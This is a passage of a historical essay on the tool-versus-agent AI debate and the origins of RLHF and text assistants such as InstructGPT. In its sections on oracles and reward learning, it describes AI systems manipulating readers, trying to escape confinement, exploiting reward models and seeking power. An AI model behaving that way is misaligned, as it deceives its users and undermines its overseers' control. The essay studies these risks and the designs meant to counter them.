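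These examples are good evidence that choice helps learning, but they depend on a very broad meaning of "action". Karnofsky would not have worried about a network giving more weight to one word than to another. Of the three meanings of "agent", most of the evidence concerns training, while Karnofsky's proposal concerned connection. Developers could train the heating program with every method on Gwern's list and still have it print its settings for the caretaker. AlphaGo could also have displayed its moves as suggestions.

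Experiments in the outside world are the exception, because the program can't try a four o'clock start unless it controls the boiler or somebody operates the boiler for it. Gwern also doubted that any sharp boundary separated a program from its surroundings. Google Maps only displays routes, but drivers follow them and so change the traffic. Google presumably also tests variations of Maps on its users to see which increase usage. Gwern called the result a "secret agent", with a goal that its users can't see. Google Maps, the original example of a tool, may therefore count as one only if we ignore the company running it.

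### The superset proof

The essay also includes what it calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. Let *T* be the set of policies that only communicate, and *A* the set of policies that may communicate or act. Every policy in *T* is also in *A*, since an agent can choose to do nothing except talk. For any score *V*, it follows that

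max *V* over *A* ≥ max *V* over *T*.

The best agent does better than the best tool if moving the valves sometimes helps, and equally well if moving them never helps, because the agent can then leave them alone.

The mathematics is correct, but it compares the best possible policies, which training may not find. Suppose a developer can run only 100 trials. A tool that chooses between 10 possible reports can try each one ten times, which gives the developer a reasonable idea of which is best. An agent that can also choose from 990 sequences of valve movements can try at most a tenth of its options, and a sequence that did well on one mild day may look best. The trained agent could easily be worse than the trained tool.

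Gwern recognised part of this problem. The proof holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and enough time left to benefit from exploration. Gwern also calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". The essay claims that agents gain an advantage over tools as computing power and data grow, but this is a prediction about engineering and doesn't follow from the proof.

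The score *V* may also leave out some losses. Suppose it measures only the money saved on heating. The best tool saves £10,000 a year, and an agent saves £12,000 by letting empty rooms get very cold. In one winter out of ten, this bursts a pipe and does £50,000 of damage, an average of £5,000 a year. The agent scores £2,000 higher but is £3,000 a year worse once the damage is included.

Adding burst pipes to *V* makes the inequality useful again, because the best agent would then keep the rooms warm enough. But developers can include only the accidents they foresee, and they have less reason to include those that would harm other people rather than themselves. The proof is therefore least helpful in the situations that first made people worry about AI.

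Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a related point in the comments on his post *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*. He argued that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less economically efficient, so a safer alternative can compete with it more easily. He hoped that the relevant developers could be convinced of this, but acknowledged that they might underestimate the danger or be caught in a race. On this view, persuasion could change what gets built by leading developers to count the risk of catastrophe against a system.

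### Bounded services in place of a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) challenged the assumption that the most useful AI would be a single general agent. He argued that people value AI for particular jobs, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no job requires every ability. He proposed thinking of advanced AI as a large collection of services, each delivering a limited result using limited time and resources.

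Drexler's proposal went beyond Karnofsky's tool AI, since some of his services act. He described self-driving cars as agents, for example. But the car that drives doesn't also have to be the system that learns, because a car maker can pool the experience of the whole fleet, train an improved version centrally and test it before release.

In the office building, one service might forecast the weather, another propose valve settings for the next 24 hours, and a third reject settings that could freeze a pipe. A service whose task ends at midnight gains nothing by preventing its replacement in the morning. Drexler applied the same reasoning to medical research, in response to other writers' worry that a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. He answered that a real research programme consists of many separate tasks, with people allocating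 money and approving trials, and that nobody would need to hand all of it to one system.

Drexler also had an answer to the bottleneck. He distinguished participating in a process from guiding it (setting its aims and judging its results) and from monitoring it for signs of trouble, and argued that only participation has to slow the process down. He made this argument about basic AI research and said that applications, which affect the world directly, would often need much more human involvement. Still, the engineer in the heating example could set temperature limits each autumn and respond to alarms, instead of spending an hour a day on the settings.

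He agreed with Gwern that competition would give machines control of fast decisions, such as in missile defence and financial trading. But he thought strategic decisions were different, because speed matters less and mistakes do more harm. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer several excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can choose one in seconds. This is persuasive if the leader can tell the options apart, but otherwise the choice is a formality, much like approving the protein in Yudkowsky's example.

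Drexler's treatment of advice is more exact. Participants in the 2012 forum discussion had raised the problem that a program predicting the effects of its recommendations would learn to influence the reader. Suppose a new boiler would save £10,000 and the manager has a 30% chance of agreeing to it, while new thermostats would save £6,000 and the manager has an 80% chance of agreeing to them. If developers score the program on what happens, recommending the boiler is worth £3,000 on average and recommending the thermostats £4,800. The program can therefore score higher by recommending the thermostats, or by describing the boiler so persuasively that the manager is much more likely to agree to it.

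Drexler's solution was to score each plan on what would follow if the manager accepted it. The boiler then scores £10,000 and the thermostats £6,000, whatever the chance of acceptance, so the program can't raise a plan's score by persuading anyone. He warned, however, that companies competing for customers might prefer systems whose advice was appealing, as already happens with news.

Bostrom had objected in advance to replacing general AI with specialised software. There are too many jobs, he wrote, and they change before anyone can write a program for each, so people would want software that could learn new jobs by itself. Drexler replied that one of the services would be developing new ones. This may answer the objection about ability, but it makes the collection of services look more like the general agent it was supposed to replace. Drexler admitted that there was "no bright line" between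 safe services and unsafe agents, and that connected services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler over several months, called the ideas important but was sceptical of many of the conclusions.

Drexler also thought people would probably build general agents anyway unless someone actively prevented it, because so many wanted to. So he and Gwern disagreed less about what would happen than about whether it was necessary. Gwern thought agents would outcompete tools on merit, while Drexler thought general agents added risk for little benefit.

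### Capable systems that pursue no goal

Shah questioned a more theoretical reason for expecting agents. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny to swap a drink for one they prefer. A trader can offer them three swaps in a row and take three pennies, leaving them with the drink they started with. Coherence arguments generalise this example to show that anyone who wants to avoid such losses must choose as if maximising the average value of some numerical score. Many writers assumed this meant that a superintelligent AI would pursue a goal.

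Shah argued that this doesn't follow. Any behaviour maximizes some score, because one can always invent a score that rewards exactly that behaviour. In Katja Grace's summary of his argument, even a creature that just twitches on the ground is a perfect maximizer by this standard. The coherence arguments concern how a system should pursue the preferences it has, but they don't show that it must have any. Grace (2021) replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the arguments still create some pressure towards goals.

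Shah himself thought a superintelligent AI would probably pursue goals by default, but he argued that alternatives were possible because the reasons were economic and not a mathematical proof. One alternative was a system that people instruct in ordinary language and that has enough common sense not to stop them from changing their minds. This closely resembles the assistants that companies released a few years later, although the resemblance alone is no evidence that his post influenced them. Another was a pair of services, one that spends an hour making a plan and one that spends an hour carrying out the next step. He did not claim to know how to build any of these. A commenter replied that agents with goals provide efficiency "for free", while the alternatives have to achieve efficiency and safety together and may turn into agents under competition.

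GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, complicated both positions. Bostrom had warned that planning inside a tool might become agent-like. A later note in Gwern's essay says this possibility had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3 showed how well a text predictor could imitate agents.

But GPT-3 also fits poorly with the claim that tools are less intelligent. It used attention, one of the internal "actions" on Gwern's list, but it selected none of its training text and ran no experiments. It acquired broad abilities from a fixed body of data, which is how Karnofsky had imagined his tool working. GPT-3 showed that passive learning could go much further than Gwern's essay had suggested, though Gwern could still answer that a model able to act would do even better.

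### An oracle that expects no reader

Armstrong also worked on making question-answering safer, in case people did choose it. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed that the oracle has the goal of escaping, and that at least one of its possible answers would eventually persuade or trick somebody into releasing it. They then looked for a reward that would make it answer honestly anyway.

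Their "counterfactual oracle" earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. On a small, randomly chosen share of occasions, which they call erasures, a machine hides the answer from everyone, waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. On all other occasions the oracle receives zero and shuts down before anyone looks at the answer. The rule is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I* is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, *o* is the oracle's answer, *F* is the true value and *S* is a score that rewards accuracy, such as −(*F* − *o*)². A manipulative answer can't work unless someone reads it, and when someone does, the oracle has nothing to gain. Its best policy is to report what it expects to happen if nobody sees the answer.

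The rule also deals with self-fulfilling forecasts. In an experiment with 26 invented companies, Armstrong and O'Rourke made each company's profit depend partly on the oracle's public forecast. A company that would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × *o* after a public forecast of *o*. If the oracle honestly forecasts 6, investors respond and the company earns 7.8, so the forecast is wrong.

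An oracle rewarded for accurate public forecasts would look for a forecast that would come true because it was announced. If the company earns 4.2 + 0.6*o* when the oracle announces *o*, then solving *o* = 4.2 + 0.6*o* gives 10.5. Announcing 10.5 gets a perfect score because the announcement changes the company's earnings to match. The counterfactual rule scores the oracle only when nobody reads its forecast, so its best answer is 6.

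A small neural network trained this way learned to predict the unread cases almost perfectly, while its error in the public cases never disappeared. That is the intended result, but the reader gets an accurate description of a world in which the forecast was never published, and has to work out what publication will change.

The method also requires many questions, about 100,000 for the oracle to receive 1,000 scores if one answer in a hundred is erased. The oracle can answer only questions whose outcomes somebody will measure, so asking whether a treatment works is useless unless doctors test the treatment even when the answer is hidden. After an erasure, nobody can safely ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

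Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits the oracle to a list of answers that its users consider safe, perhaps only "yes" and "no". Longer answers bring back the risk. If the users trust messages of up to 5 bits but need to choose between 1,024 possibilities, which takes 10 bits, they might ask two oracles for half the answer each. Unless they can check the first half before requesting the second, the two halves could combine into a dangerous message. This oracle can also make self-fulfilling forecasts, since people always read its answers.

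These ideas reached DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) drew diagrams of what different AI designs would have an incentive to influence. In one example, a trusted system predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, and the prediction comes true because it drives the company into bankruptcy. The diagrams showed that the counterfactual rule removes the incentive to make such self-fulfilling predictions. The paper also analysed Drexler's services and cited Gwern's essay in describing tool AI.

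This was a study of designs, however, and neither it nor Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment applied the reward rule to a language model. Ordinary text prediction already avoids the problem in training, because the model's guess can't change text that people have already written. RLHF comes close to reversing the rule, since its score depends on which answers people prefer after reading them. A persuasive answer can therefore earn a high score even if it is wrong.

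## 2015–early 2022: from game-playing agents to text assistants

While writers on forums argued over whether tools would turn into agents, the leading AI laboratories were already trying to build agents. They trained programs to play video games, move robots and click through web pages. By early 2022, OpenAI was selling a language model that followed written instructions, and researchers at DeepMind and the new company Anthropic were also writing about text assistants. People who worked on AI safety developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which did much to make such assistants useful.

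### Games, robots and web pages

DeepMind became known for a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen's pixels and the score. In 2016 its AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. OpenAI, founded in December 2015, had similar ambitions. Its co-founder John Schulman told Kara Manke of the University of California, Berkeley, that he had taken up reinforcement learning as a graduate student because robots needed so much separate engineering for each demonstration. He hoped robots could learn by trial and error instead.

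In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, software that let an AI use ordinary programs the way a person does, by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. It offered more than a thousand games and other training environments. World of Bits, a 2017 project by researchers at Stanford and OpenAI, applied the same idea to websites. Its tasks ranged from clicking a particular button to booking a flight, so people at OpenAI were working on something like the agent in the train example five years before ChatGPT.

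OpenAI's best-known project of the period was a set of programs for Dota 2, a complicated battle game, which learned mainly by playing against copies of themselves. One of them beat a leading professional in a one-against-one match in 2017, and a team of five beat the world champions in 2019. OpenAI also trained an agent to score 74,500 on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* using a single human demonstration, by having it practise from carefully chosen moments in that demonstration. OpenAI kept the aim behind Universe after that project ended. In 2022 it was still describing a model that used keypresses and mouse movements as a step towards "general computer-using agents".

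All these programs were agents in the training sense, but they had very little connection to the outside world. At worst, a mistake by the Dota program lost it a game. Karnofsky had been worried about general AI, so he and his allies had no particular reason to object to game-playing programs, and the laboratories had little reason to defend them. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* appeared in the same year as Universe, but OpenAI already thought agents were worth building.

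Safety researchers also mostly assumed that AI systems would be agents. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) found that earlier reviews of AI safety had usually assumed a "delegate agent", which acts on a person's behalf, often in the physical world. One of its examples is a 2016 paper on concrete safety problems by Amodei, Schulman, Paul Christiano and others. According to Kenton and colleagues, that paper concentrated on autonomous agents with direct control over the world and saw relatively little potential for harm in systems that only speak or make recommendations.

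That comes close to Karnofsky's argument, but the 2016 paper drew a different conclusion. If agents are the dangerous kind of AI, one response is to build something else, but the paper proposed studying how to make agents safe. Two of the people who wrote it later ran work on language models.

Arguments for oracles continued mainly on forums. The LessWrong post *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* discussed the argument that an oracle might only need to last until all existing thinking about AI was obsolete. Its author hated this argument and called it an excuse to press on without a plan, but admitted that it had "a kernel of truth".

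### Approval in place of goals

Christiano had meanwhile proposed something between a tool and the agents that worried Yudkowsky. In a 2014 forum post, *Recent AI safety work*, he listed ideas for "building useful agents without goals". The main one was the approval-directed agent, which he described in an essay that Arbital's *Approval directed agents* reproduces.

The essay has two characters, a person called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano suggested that, given a good enough question-answering system, a simple loop could do this:

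```
1  for each action in possible_actions:
2      rating = answer("How good would Hugh think this action is?")
3      if rating is the best so far, keep this action
4  execute(best action)
```

This closely resembles the master program that Tallinn had described to Karnofsky as a danger. Christiano thought the important difference was the question in line 2. Karnofsky's program predicts what an action will lead to and scores the result, so a terrible action can get a high score if the scoring rule is odd. Arthur never scores results, and it doesn't take an action that would horrify Hugh, however well that action might serve some goal.

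Christiano also expected mistakes to be milder. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly and somebody notices, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem.

Hugh still has to choose his ratings well. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows whether it is safe. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the other, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Christiano's remedy was to rate needless caution only slightly below the best action. If Hugh gives 0.995 for stopping at a sound bridge, stopping has an expected rating of 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.995. That is higher than the 0.99 for driving, so Arthur stops.

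The drawback is that Arthur can't do better than Hugh's judgement allows. In chess, he plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano hoped to raise this limit by giving Hugh more time, more assistants and eventually help from earlier versions of Arthur. He was less sure that anyone could build a very capable Arthur without goal-directed behaviour arising somewhere inside, and called this probably the most important question to follow up.

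Christiano had given up the central feature of tool AI, since Arthur acts while Hugh is, in the essay's words, "relaxing on the beach". But he kept the idea that a person's judgement should settle each action. As a small practical example, he described a function he had recently written to choose between two methods for a calculation. He pointed out that he could have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict what he would say. Three years later, he and his colleagues did much the same for a robot.

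### Teaching a robot to do a backflip

Christiano joined OpenAI's safety team. In June 2017, he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, Leike and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, published the method that became RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* aimed to use reinforcement learning on tasks that come without a score. It is unclear, for example, how to write a formula that measures how well a robot has cleaned a table or scrambled an egg, and a robot trained on a rough formula could earn points without doing the job. The paper linked this problem to warnings by Bostrom and others about AI whose objectives don't match people's values.

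One test was to teach a simulated robot called Hopper to do a backflip. At first Hopper moved at random. The software showed a person two clips of Hopper's movements, each one or two seconds long. The person picked the clip that looked more like a backflip, or marked the two as equally good or impossible to compare.

A second neural network, the reward model, then learns to predict these choices. It gives every moment of a clip a score and adds the scores up. If the two clips have totals of *A* and *B*, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

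*e*^*A* / (*e*^*A* + *e*^*B*).

With totals of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that the person will choose the first clip is about 73%. If they do, the prediction was fairly good, and training changes the reward model only a little. If they choose the second, the penalty is about four times as large, and training pushes the first total down and the second up. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings similarly gives the chance that one will beat the other.

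Finally, reinforcement learning trains Hopper to get the highest total score from the reward model. As Hopper's movements improve, the person gets better clips to compare, and their new choices improve the reward model. These steps all run at the same time.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes answer even easy comparisons carelessly. They also trained three reward models and showed people the pairs on which their predictions differed most, although on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

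| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight standard tasks with simulated robots | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true score |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games, but no success on the first level of *Q\*bert* |
| Hopper's backflip | 900, in under an hour | Repeated backflips with upright landings |
| A two-legged robot running on one leg | 800, in under an hour | Learned |
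| Keeping level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 | Mostly learned, with confusion when the background changed |

The main achievement of Christiano and colleagues was training agents with so little human feedback. They needed human judgements on less than 1% of what the agent did. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari game cost about $25. Akrour and colleagues had used the same basic approach in 2012, but on much simpler problems. Wilson and colleagues had tried a similar way of asking for comparisons that year, with a computer simulating the person's answers. Since these ideas had already been published, someone else would probably have combined them with modern neural networks eventually, though perhaps not so soon.

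The experiments also revealed a problem that later mattered for chatbots. When the researchers collected all the comparisons before training began, the agent exploited gaps in what the reward model had learned. In *Pong*, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies. An agent trained this way pursues the approval that the reward model predicts, which can differ from the approval people would actually give.

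RLHF therefore resembles Christiano's earlier proposal but does not implement it. Both replace a goal written by a programmer with a prediction of human judgement. However, Hugh thinks about each action for hours, while the contractors answered in three to five seconds. Hopper also maximises its total score over time, so it may accept a badly rated moment to get better ones later, which Arthur would never do. RLHF was a way of making agents do what people want, and had nothing to do with leaving action to people.

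### From clips to sentences

RLHF works only if people can tell which result is better. That is easy for a backflip and much harder for a legal opinion or a scientific paper. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI proposed two ways to help the human judge, both using question-answering systems.

One proposal was debate, in which two AIs argue and a person judges. Suppose someone asks whether a 400-page contract is safe to sign. One AI says it is. The other disagrees and points to a clause on page 212 that makes the signer liable for the other party's debts. The person can read that clause and decide who is right without reading the rest. The hope is that a false answer will be hard to defend against an equally capable opponent looking for its weakest point.

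The other was amplification, which Christiano developed with Amodei and Buck Shlegeris. For example, a person who has to summarise a long book can give each chapter to an AI assistant and combine the summaries into one. Developers then train a new model to produce the combined summary directly. This model is a better assistant than the last one, so the person can use it for a harder task.

In either scheme, the AI answers questions and a person makes the decision, so these proposals are much closer to oracle AI than to the Dota programs. But they were meant to produce a trustworthy judgement that could serve as a training score, and a developer could use that score to train either an agent or an oracle. *Alignment of Language Agents* pointed out in 2021 that researchers had so far tried these schemes only on toy problems.

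Debate and amplification both need an AI that can discuss things in ordinary language, and this was one of OpenAI's reasons for applying RLHF to text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) cited both schemes in explaining that language matters most where an agent has to report back to its human supervisor. They believed that learning from human judgements of language was a key to making reinforcement learning "practical and safe for real-world tasks". Geoffrey Irving, who had led the work on debate, was a co-author, as were Christiano and Amodei.

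"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) used a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year. People read four possible continuations of a passage and chose the best, for example the most cheerful. After the model was trained on 5,000 such choices, people preferred its text to the original model's about 86% of the time.

Training on text needed one extra safeguard. A model that cares only about the reward model's score may drift into strange text that happens to score well, so Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

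*R* = *r* − *β* log(*π* / *ρ*).

Here *r* is the reward model's score for a piece of text, *π* is the chance that the model in training would write it, *ρ* is the chance that the original model would, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. Text that both models are equally likely to write gets no penalty, because log 1 is 0. Text that the model in training is ten times as likely to write as the original model gets a penalty of about 2.3*β*.

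Summaries went less well. After 60,000 judgements, the models had become what Ziegler and colleagues called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the article and skipped the introductory chat. The hired raters liked this, possibly because copied sentences are quick to check for accuracy. But they did not prefer the results to an article's first three sentences. The researchers and the raters also often disagreed. They chose the same summary out of four only 46% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time.

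A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, dealt with this by managing the raters more closely. They gave the raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their work. When comparing two summaries, raters now agreed with researchers 77% of the time. The team used about 65,000 comparisons to train models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to those written by the posts' own writers 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

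Longer summaries accounted for part of the improvement, but most of it remained after a correction for length. Christiano led the team, and Amodei was again an author. The team wrote that it was motivated partly by "longer-term concerns" about AI that doesn't do what people want. It also gave a practical reason: training a model to imitate people does not teach it that inventing a fact is worse than choosing a slightly different word.

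### InstructGPT

By then OpenAI was selling GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers inside a network that training adjusts), but it was awkward to use. When a customer typed "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old", the model might continue with a list of similar requests, such as one about the big bang. The OpenAI researcher Jan Leike gave this example to the journalist Jeremy Kahn (*OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, 2022). Any base model has the same difficulty with a question about trains.

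Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe the remedy in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three steps. First, the contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some their own, and the model learned to imitate those answers. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the researchers trained the language model on 31,000 further prompts, using the reward model's scores for its answers.

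OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. When the two models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of instructions being followed. On tasks that required using only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

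The extra training also took little computing power. For the largest model it used about 60 petaflop/s-days, under 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers, more of this work was a better investment than a bigger model. In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for everyone who used its paid service.

A company with no interest in safety would have made the same decision, but people at OpenAI gave safety reasons at the time. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Kahn that a general AI "must not just be smart, but safe". Ouyang and colleagues described RLHF as an important building block for several proposals to control superhuman AI, including debate and amplification. They also said they wanted techniques that cost little, because developers might not adopt expensive ones.

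The route from the safety debate to the product is also unusually easy to follow. Christiano wrote about replacing goals with approval, led the 2017 paper and the work on summaries, and then ran OpenAI's team for aligning language models, as Filan (2021) recounts. He also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. Schulman, who led the team that later made ChatGPT, told Manke that the method came from OpenAI's safety team. He said he decided "to jump on the bandwagon" around the time GPT-3 finished training, because he saw the potential of the research.

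This history supports an influence on methods, and work by outsiders suggests how far it went. Böhm and colleagues trained a summariser on human ratings in 2019, at the same time as Ziegler's team and with a similar method. Google's FLAN and another model called T0 learned to follow instructions from collections of existing language tasks, without human rankings, so instruction-following assistants were coming anyway. But InstructGPT did much better on prompts from OpenAI's customers. When each model was compared with the same baseline, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 73% of the time, FLAN's 30% and T0's 27%. The safety researchers probably made good assistants arrive sooner, but it is harder to argue that nobody would have made any without them.

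InstructGPT wasn't much like an oracle either. Customers asked it to write something in nearly half of their prompts, and to answer a question in only about 15%. It also followed instructions in most cases, even when the result could cause harm. When asked to be as biased as possible, it gave more toxic answers than GPT-3 did. Karnofsky had accepted in 2011 that a tool would carry this danger.

Whether RLHF made the model more of an agent depends on what "agent" means. InstructGPT still produced only text, so its connection to the world had not changed. But its training had become more like that of the game-playing agents, because it now learned to earn a score. Bengio and colleagues later cited this kind of training as a source of goals. Schulman disagreed in his interview with Manke, saying that such models learn to produce "a single message that gets high approval from a human reader"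 and have no long-term goals, so they have no reason to want to change the outside world. His argument is quite close to Christiano's case for approval-direction. It depends on developers scoring one message at a time, so it does not apply to a model scored on finishing a week's work.

### The returns to scale

RLHF explains how language models became assistants, but not why laboratories that had been training game players were building such large ones. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), attributes the change to computing power. He writes that OpenAI "deeply internalized" the importance of scale around 2017, when several projects kept improving as they used more computing power. The company then sought far more computing power than it had planned for and concentrated on a few kinds of research that could use it.

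A footnote to the essay lists the three projects: self-play, the method behind the Dota programs; robotics; and a network trained to predict text, which led to the GPT models. OpenAI backed agents, in the first two projects, alongside text predictors, so it did not begin scaling up out of a preference for tools. The text predictors turned out to be the most useful.

A Dota program that has played for thousands of years of game time is very good at Dota, but text covers almost every subject. People had already written enormous amounts of it, and one model trained on it could translate, summarise and answer questions. Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind similarly wrote that predicting the next word is so difficult that training for it produces a very general system.

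Pachocki was writing nine years after the events, and a company that sells models that need a lot of computing has reason to tell its history as a story about computing, but his account matches the papers of the time. Stiennon and colleagues opened theirs by saying that large-scale training on text had become increasingly common because it performed so well. If OpenAI had chosen text predictors to avoid the dangers of agents, Pachocki would have had good reason to say so in an essay that calls for "extreme caution" and for slowing development where necessary. He mentions safety instead as the reason for wanting to be at the frontier at all, and says that progress on alignment has usually been closely tied to progress in general, with RLHF as one of his two examples.

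### Why Anthropic chose a text assistant

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei, who led the new company, had heard the case for tool AI ten years earlier and had read a draft of Karnofsky's critique, so Anthropic is a good place to look for that argument's influence. That December, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) explained why Anthropic was working on a text-based assistant that would be "helpful, honest, and harmless".

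They wanted to study alignment directly, and large language models had recently given them the first general and capable AI to study. People can ask a text assistant about anything, so it can fail in many ways, and researchers can see where they are making progress and compare techniques on the same system. They also thought the work would reduce the harm from existing models. If it succeeded, they would have a starting point for more advanced AI, and if it kept failing, that would be a reason for more caution in building larger models.

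These are reasons to study a general system that happens to use text, but none of them is that a text-only system is safer than one that acts. The paper even calls its subject "a natural language agent", and it measures how well models learn people's preferences partly to predict how well reinforcement learning would work later.

Anthropic's simplest method for getting a base model to respond like a helpful assistant was to place 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before the user's question. Askell and colleagues worried that a model merely imitating an assistant might imply that it could book a flight. They saw this as a problem of honesty, because the model might mislead someone about its abilities, whereas the older debate over tool and agent AI had focused on whether a system could make the booking at all.

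Anthropic's researchers did consider a concern from the safety literature that bears on agents. They thought of adding "handleable" to their three aims, meaning that an assistant should respond to correction and carry out instructions as people intended them. They compared this to "corrigibility", researchers' term for an AI that doesn't resist correction. But an assistant can be handleable whether it writes text or drives a car, so this aim gave Anthropic no reason to stay with text.

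The 14 conversations also show how little was needed to make an assistant. Anyone with a large enough base model could have made a basic one in an afternoon, while the models of 2021 were far from able to control a web browser reliably. Any laboratory with Anthropic's staff and equipment would probably have chosen text too, and nothing in the paper indicates that Anthropic rejected a more agent-like option.

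### Why DeepMind's researchers started with language

*Alignment of Language Agents*, published the same year, has a much clearer connection to the older debate. Kenton and colleagues define a language agent as a machine learning system that can act only by producing text. They discuss the 2012 oracle paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom at some length and call it "foundational" for their own.

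Kenton and colleagues distinguished language agents from oracles, which only answer questions. A language agent may also hold a conversation or play a text game. Armstrong and his co-authors assumed an oracle at least as intelligent as a person, locked in a box. Kenton and colleagues made no such assumption, so they could discuss GPT-3 and the harm it might already do. They also focused less on confinement than on how developers might train a system to do things they never intended, such as deceiving or manipulating its users.

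They gave three reasons for working on language agents before other kinds. Language models were improving quickly. People would probably find an explanation in words easier to follow than a robot's movements. And a system that can only write is less able to take control of its surroundings, so it is "arguably safer" and should be easier to control.

The last of these is the argument for oracle AI, which researchers at a leading laboratory made, with a citation, before chat assistants became popular. It easily passes the tests of a stated reason and a traceable route. But Kenton and colleagues were advising safety researchers on what to study first, not telling DeepMind what to build. They expected language models to arrive anyway, and gave the likely demand for language systems and the ease of releasing software as further reasons for starting there.

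They also repeated two standard objections. A clever enough language agent might persuade the people controlling it to give it more power. The line between the two kinds of agent is also "fuzzy", they wrote, since somebody could connect a language agent's output to machinery. Tallinn had raised the second objection about Karnofsky's program in 2011. OpenAI would soon make such a connection, between a language model and a web browser.

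### People and money

The people in this history knew one another well. In October 2013 Amodei and Karnofsky met Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and the researcher Jacob Steinhardt to discuss the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. The institute published an edited record of the conversation in January 2014.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that Karnofsky ran, announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The announcement disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. She later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021 and went to work at Anthropic in 2025.

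The people who developed RLHF and the first assistants certainly could have heard the argument for tool AI, because the man who did the most to popularize it shared a house with two of them and sat on their employer's board.

However, these links establish only that these people had access to the ideas. Friends can discuss an idea for years and still reject it, and Amodei and Christiano spent the year of the grant teaching simulated robots and game-playing programs to act. Their shared concern about AI may also explain both the friendships and the choice of employer, in which case the links resulted from beliefs they already held.

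By the time Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, he relied less on the distinction between tools and agents. In 2016 he wrote that he had once supposed AI experts must have good reasons for not worrying about the risks, and had thought this distinction was a strong candidate for one. He changed his mind as he got to know the field better. If he did influence OpenAI's research from 2017, it is far from certain that he pushed it towards tools.

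The grant is weak evidence too, for similar reasons. Karnofsky's seat on the board let him ask questions and object to plans, but only a record of the board's discussions could show that he objected to an agent or argued for a text assistant. A memo from an engineer proposing to drop work like Universe because agents were dangerous would be stronger evidence. The published reasons for the move to language are that the models kept improving, customers liked the results, and researchers needed an AI they could talk to.

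## 2021–2022: WebGPT, internet access and the making of ChatGPT

In December 2021 OpenAI presented WebGPT, a language model with access to the live internet. It searched the web, followed links and wrote answers with citations. A chat version later became ChatGPT.

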